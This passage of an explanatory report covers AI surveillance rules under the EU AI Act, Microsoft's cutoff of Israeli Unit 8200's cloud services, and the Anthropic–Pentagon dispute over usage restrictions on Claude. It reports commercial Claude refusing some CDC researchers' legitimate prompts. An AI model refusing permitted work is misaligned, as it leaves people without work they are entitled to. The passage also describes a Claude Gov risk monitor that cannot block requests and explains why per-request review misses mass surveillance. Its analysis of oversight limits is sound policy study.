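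Deployers must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless EU or national law provides otherwise. Shaun Thompson sued the Metropolitan Police about three months after his stop, so six months would have been enough. Alek Schott sued 15 months after a Texas deputy pulled him over, and by then a deployer that kept logs only for the minimum period could have deleted them.

Article 26 also covers face searches in recorded footage. Police who use such a search to find a suspect or convicted person must request authorization, in advance or within 48 hours, from a court or an administrative authority whose decision is binding. If the request is refused, they must stop the search and delete the data. But they need no authorization for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts directly linked to an offense.

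The search that led Kentucky police to Alain Vizcay Osorio began with a still from a bank's camera and would probably fit that exception. He would have had to rely on another part of Article 26, which bars police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output.

### Article 5: live identification and predicted offenders

Article 5 bans certain uses of AI outright. One of them is live remote biometric identification by police in publicly accessible places, but the ban has three exceptions. Police may use it when strictly necessary to:

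- search for missing people or for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- find a suspect in one of the serious crimes on a separate list, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

A short delay between the camera and the search still counts as live, so police can't get around the ban by waiting a minute.

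Even within these exceptions, police can use the technology only if their country has passed a law allowing it. They must assess its impact on fundamental rights, limit where and for how long they use it, and look only for specifically targeted people. A court or independent authority must approve each use beforehand. In an emergency, police can start first, but they must request approval within 24 hours and stop immediately if it is denied.

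If the Act applied to London's system, someone outside the police would have to approve each deployment, and people wanted for ordinary theft could not be on the watchlist.

The ban on predicting crime is narrower. Police may not use AI to assess the risk that a person will commit an offense if the assessment rests solely on profiling or personality traits. They may use it to support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. Detectives may therefore use software to help evaluate someone they already reasonably suspect, but not to pick likely burglars from the whole population.

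The ban's reach depends heavily on the word "solely." A supplier could add one old police report to a score otherwise based on age, income and address, then argue that the score no longer relies only on profiling. The ban would have little effect if one weak fact were enough to avoid it, so regulators will have to decide whether the facts connect the person to a crime.

### What applies now and what starts later

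The rules on high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation took effect on July 27.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Article 5's bans on live identification by police and on predicting crime from profiles, with their exceptions |
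| August 2, 2025 | Rules on penalties |
| December 2, 2027 | Articles 12, 14 and 26 for systems on the Annex III list |
| August 2, 2028 | The same duties for high-risk AI in certain regulated products |
| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Article 5 is therefore in force, but the Act does not yet require the two-person check, the biometric logs or the stop button. Until December 2027, a police force that meets all of Article 5's conditions can use live facial recognition without them.

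A supplier that has put even one unit of a product on the market before December 2, 2027 can keep selling the same model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. If a city's police bought a face search product in 2028 that first went on sale in 2026, they could use it without meeting the new duties until August 2, 2030. A private stadium with the same product would have no fixed deadline. This gives suppliers a reason to launch products early and avoid major redesigns, including some that might make a product safer. The bans in Article 5 apply to both old and new systems.

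A separate transitional rule covers AI in the EU's large databases, such as those on visas and border crossings. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the rule.

### The national security exclusion

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whatever type of organization uses it. A private contractor that runs a system only for counterespionage is therefore exempt, while an intelligence agency that uses AI to investigate crimes can be covered.

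Suppose a company sells the same face search software to the police and an intelligence service. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, the software is high-risk and the company must build in the required controls. The police must then assign trained overseers and keep the logs. The intelligence service has neither of these duties, even though its software has the same stop button.

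If the company sells the software only to intelligence services that do no police work, the Act does not require a stop button. National law and the European Convention on Human Rights still apply, but the Act provides no regulator to inspect the system and requires no minimum log that could help a court.

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If an agency first uses a tool against foreign spies and later against drug dealers, the later use brings the tool under the Act. But outsiders may struggle to discover the change in purpose, because the agency probably keeps its use of the tool secret.

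### How enforceable the duties are

Supporters of the Act can point to its fines, which run up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules on high-risk systems, and up to €35 million or 7% for using a banned system. People can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. Equality bodies and other public authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents through that regulator, which must request them from the supplier or user if necessary. When a high-risk system contributes to a decision that significantly affects someone, that person can generally ask what part the system played.

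These powers go well beyond those in the US government's AI memo. The passenger-data ruling shows that courts can turn a vague requirement for human review into specific duties, such as setting written criteria and keeping a record of each check.

The opposing argument is that the duties weaken where the state has the most power over people. Police and border agencies can be exempt from the two-person check, and intelligence services can be exempt from the whole Act. Police and border systems are registered in a non-public part of the EU's database of high-risk AI, and national law can restrict a person's right to an explanation. Each country also decides whether its public authorities can be fined, so the largest penalties may never apply to a police force.

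This criticism is strongest for national security, where the exclusion removes every duty. It is weaker for live facial recognition, because police who avoid the second checker still need outside approval. Crime maps, plate readers and crowd cameras fall outside Article 14 even without an exception, because the Commission's draft does not count them as high-risk.

Enforcement will also depend on staff and money. The CJEU stressed that regulators and passenger information units must have the resources to carry out their checks. The AI Act's duties now start 16 months late, partly because countries had not set up the authorities meant to enforce them.

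## Suppliers that restrict or withdraw surveillance services

European law requires suppliers to build in a stop button for their customers. A supplier can also cut off a customer by switching off a service that runs on the supplier's own computers or by refusing to sell. Flock added restrictions to its product after police misused it but kept selling to them. Microsoft refused something to an Israeli intelligence unit, and the AI company Anthropic refused something to the US Defense Department, both far more powerful customers than the police.

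### Microsoft and the stored phone calls

On August 6, 2025, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Berger (2025) writes in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* that the unit turned to Microsoft because its own systems could not hold the calls of an entire population. The archive held up to 8,000 terabytes in a Dutch data center, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, and people in the unit described their ambition as "a million calls an hour."

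The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) summarizes reports that officers used the calls to prepare airstrikes in Gaza, and that the Israeli military could compare them with the output of its AI targeting systems. One of those systems, Lavender, scored people from 0 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. A source said reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the person was male. The military says such systems assist analysts and do not replace human decisions.

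Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli defense ministry. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and found no evidence that the ministry had broken the company's terms of service. It cautioned that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did in clouds run by other companies. The calls turned out to be in Microsoft's own cloud, which this caveat did not cover.

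After the Guardian article, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, but the company also promises not to read customers' files in this kind of investigation, so nobody opened the ministry's files. The reviewers relied on business records such as financial statements and emails, according to *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to staff from Microsoft's president, Smith. They found evidence that the ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services, which supported parts of the Guardian's account.

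Such records can show how much data a customer stores and which services it uses, but not whose calls it has recorded or why. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian had sources with information Microsoft could not access. Without those sources, the company would probably have kept its May conclusion. It could have learned more by opening the files, but it would then have been going through private phone calls itself, and other customers would have had reason to worry about their own data.

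### What Microsoft cut off, and what the unit did next

On September 25, 2025, Microsoft announced that it had disabled some subscriptions for one unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense, including cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel, and many Office and Windows licenses stayed active. In May 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation complained that the company had still not explained exactly which services it had suspended.

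Unit 8200 appears to have moved the calls out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, probably weeks before the cutoff. Intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Military officials told Israeli news outlets that they had backed up the data and that the cutoff had not damaged their operations. There is no evidence that Microsoft's withdrawal ended the surveillance.

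Microsoft writes in its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* that it gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services had complied with the terms. The summary describes no notice or remedy for the people whose calls the unit had stored.

Some Microsoft staff may have known more than headquarters did about the ministry's use of its systems. The head of Microsoft Israel left in May 2026 after an internal investigation into the subsidiary's work with the ministry, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. The Decoder, citing Globes, reports that investigators looked at whether the subsidiary had been open with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Microsoft has since begun reviewing how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries. It has also opened an anonymous reporting channel,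 through which employees who know what a customer is doing can tell the company much more than it could learn from storage bills.

### Anthropic's terms and the Pentagon's

Anthropic's language model, Claude, can analyze large amounts of text and use other software to carry out tasks. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, has used a version named Claude Gov since March 2025. The usage policy for the department allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

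In fall 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The company also believed that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

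According to Tom's Hardware, Amodei pointed out that the government can buy information on the average American. Suppose an agency lawfully buys the location and purchase records of a million people. Its analysts can read perhaps a few thousand files, so most people's data goes unread. A language model could write a profile of each person. The shortage of staff had protected most people's privacy in practice, and that protection would disappear without any change in the law.

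Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic at a meeting on February 24, 2026, that its concerns were "understandable," but that the department had other suppliers who had never raised them and would never hold a veto over it. The department argued that the military answers to the law and the president, not to a company's terms of service. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, later told the court that the company had wanted officials to call it in real time for an exception to one of its restrictions. Anthropic had offered such exceptions as a concession, but a commander might well see making that call during an operation as asking a company for permission.

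Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first would treat the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it. Amodei publicly refused the day before the deadline. He had repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

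On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the military up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The department formally excluded the company on March 3 under two laws, so Anthropic challenged the exclusion in two courts.

### Why the two courts disagreed

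In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27 on nearly all its claims. The 2010 law at issue covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and Lin found that openly insisting on contract terms did not fit that definition. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning contractors from dealing with Anthropic.

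On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, ruled 2–1 for the government under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports the majority's view that training a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulation even if the motive is good. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably worry that a critical defense system might "fail to engage," according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law to address threats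 such as foreign sabotage, not safety restrictions that an American company openly builds into its product.

The courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic could technically enforce its restrictions on military use. Lin found that it could not and described the restrictions as purely contractual. The appeals court thought the company could enforce them through training. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. This was probably the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which Lin said had been using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov.

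Both views are partly right. Anthropic can't alter a model after delivering it, but it decides how the next one behaves. The department tests each new model before using it, which should reveal most refusals, though perhaps not one that occurs only in rare circumstances.

The California injunction stands for now, but so does the exclusion under the 2018 law, so the department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in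 three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Neither ruling settled whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans.

### OpenAI's agreement

Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the department. Its contract presumably includes an "any lawful use" provision, because Hegseth had ordered in January that every contract for AI services include one. The contract reportedly also includes a "safety layer." In an internal memo that the news site The Information published, Amodei called this layer "safety theater" and described much of what OpenAI and the department had said about it as lies.

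Amodei was writing about a competitor on the day his company lost its government business, so his opinion is weak evidence. The layer's value would depend on whether it can block a request and whether anyone at OpenAI can see what it has blocked. The monitor on Claude Gov meets neither condition. It scores each prompt for risk but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case.

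### What a supplier can see and stop

| Means of control | How the two companies used it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms and usage policies | Both prohibited mass surveillance, Anthropic only of Americans | The supplier has to find out about a violation |
| Technical limits | Claude Gov scores prompts for risk | The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores |
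| Refusal by the model | Commercial Claude refused some of the CDC's prompts | It can block legitimate work and miss forbidden work |
| Shutting off access | Microsoft disabled storage and AI services | It works only on the supplier's own systems, and the customer can move |
| Refusing to supply | Anthropic rejected the department's terms | Another supplier may accept them |

Microsoft could interrupt its service because the service ran in Microsoft's own data centers. Anthropic cannot do the same with Claude on the department's systems. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a deployed model, or view the department's prompts. If analysts used Claude to profile Americans, Anthropic would therefore learn of it only if someone told the company.

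Questioning how its technology is used can also be risky for a supplier. The department complained that an Anthropic executive, in a comment to a software vendor, had questioned the use of the company's technology in a military operation. Lin noted that Anthropic took no action to stop that use, and that Amodei later told the department the company had no objection. When the appeals court described what was probably the same incident, it treated the dispute over the contract's limits as a reason to doubt that Claude would perform when needed.

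A model can refuse a request without the supplier seeing it. But mass surveillance is hard to recognize from a single request. An analyst with a warrant might ask for a summary of one suspect's movements, and a program that profiles a million people could send the same request a million times, each with a different name. If the model handles each request separately, it cannot detect the mass surveillance. Someone would have to count the requests, and on a classified system only the customer can do that.

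### The case for letting suppliers refuse

Secret surveillance has few effective overseers. Berger argues that Israel's intelligence services have strong incentives to adopt more intrusive methods after being criticized for failing to prevent the October 2023 Hamas attack. Other government bodies are unlikely to second-guess them, and courts in many democracies tend to defer on national security. The Washington appeals court deferred somewhat in April when it declined to suspend Anthropic's exclusion, partly because it did not want to manage how the department obtained AI during an active military conflict.

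A supplier is outside the agency, has something the agency wants, and knows its product's weaknesses. Amodei presented his restrictions partly as a judgment about how Claude behaves, including where it fails, and a customer that has never trained such a model is less able to make that judgment. A supplier that refuses to sell also leaves the government free to find another, and Lin stressed that nobody disputed the department's right to do so.

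### The case for leaving the decision to governments and courts

Voters can't remove Amodei or Smith as they can a government. A company that prohibits surveillance may later permit it for a sufficiently valuable contract. Microsoft cut off Unit 8200 after a newspaper investigation and amid pressure from employees and investors, so a program that stayed out of the news might have continued. Microsoft also acted without examining the recordings. A court can hear both sides, publish its reasons and demand evidence that a supplier has promised not to look at, and people under surveillance can sometimes sue.

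Suppliers can also do harm by withdrawing services. Berger, who generally favors their role, warns that they must be extremely cautious about cutting off a security agency that stores data with them, and must not end lawful and justified programs. It is also hard to decide which products to withhold, since governments use Word and Excel too. If cutoffs become common, agencies may avoid companies that might impose them. Israeli defense units have already moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, according to The Decoder. Both companies had agreed to build data centers in Israel that were meant to keep government data out of foreign regulators' reach.

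These are good reasons for elected governments to have the final say on what surveillance is legal, but weaker reasons to make every supplier accept "all lawful uses" before legislators have considered what AI makes possible. Courts alone can't make up for that delay, because they can rule only on programs that come before them, and the Border Patrol tried to keep its tracking of drivers out of court documents.

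The public also benefits from knowing what suppliers refuse to do. Anthropic stated its restrictions openly, so voters and members of Congress could debate them. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, warned that the Washington ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The ruling also gives suppliers a reason to put their limits only in contracts, because it relied on restrictions that Anthropic had trained into Claude. On a classified system, suppliers would then have no technical way to enforce those limits and would be unlikely to learn of violations.
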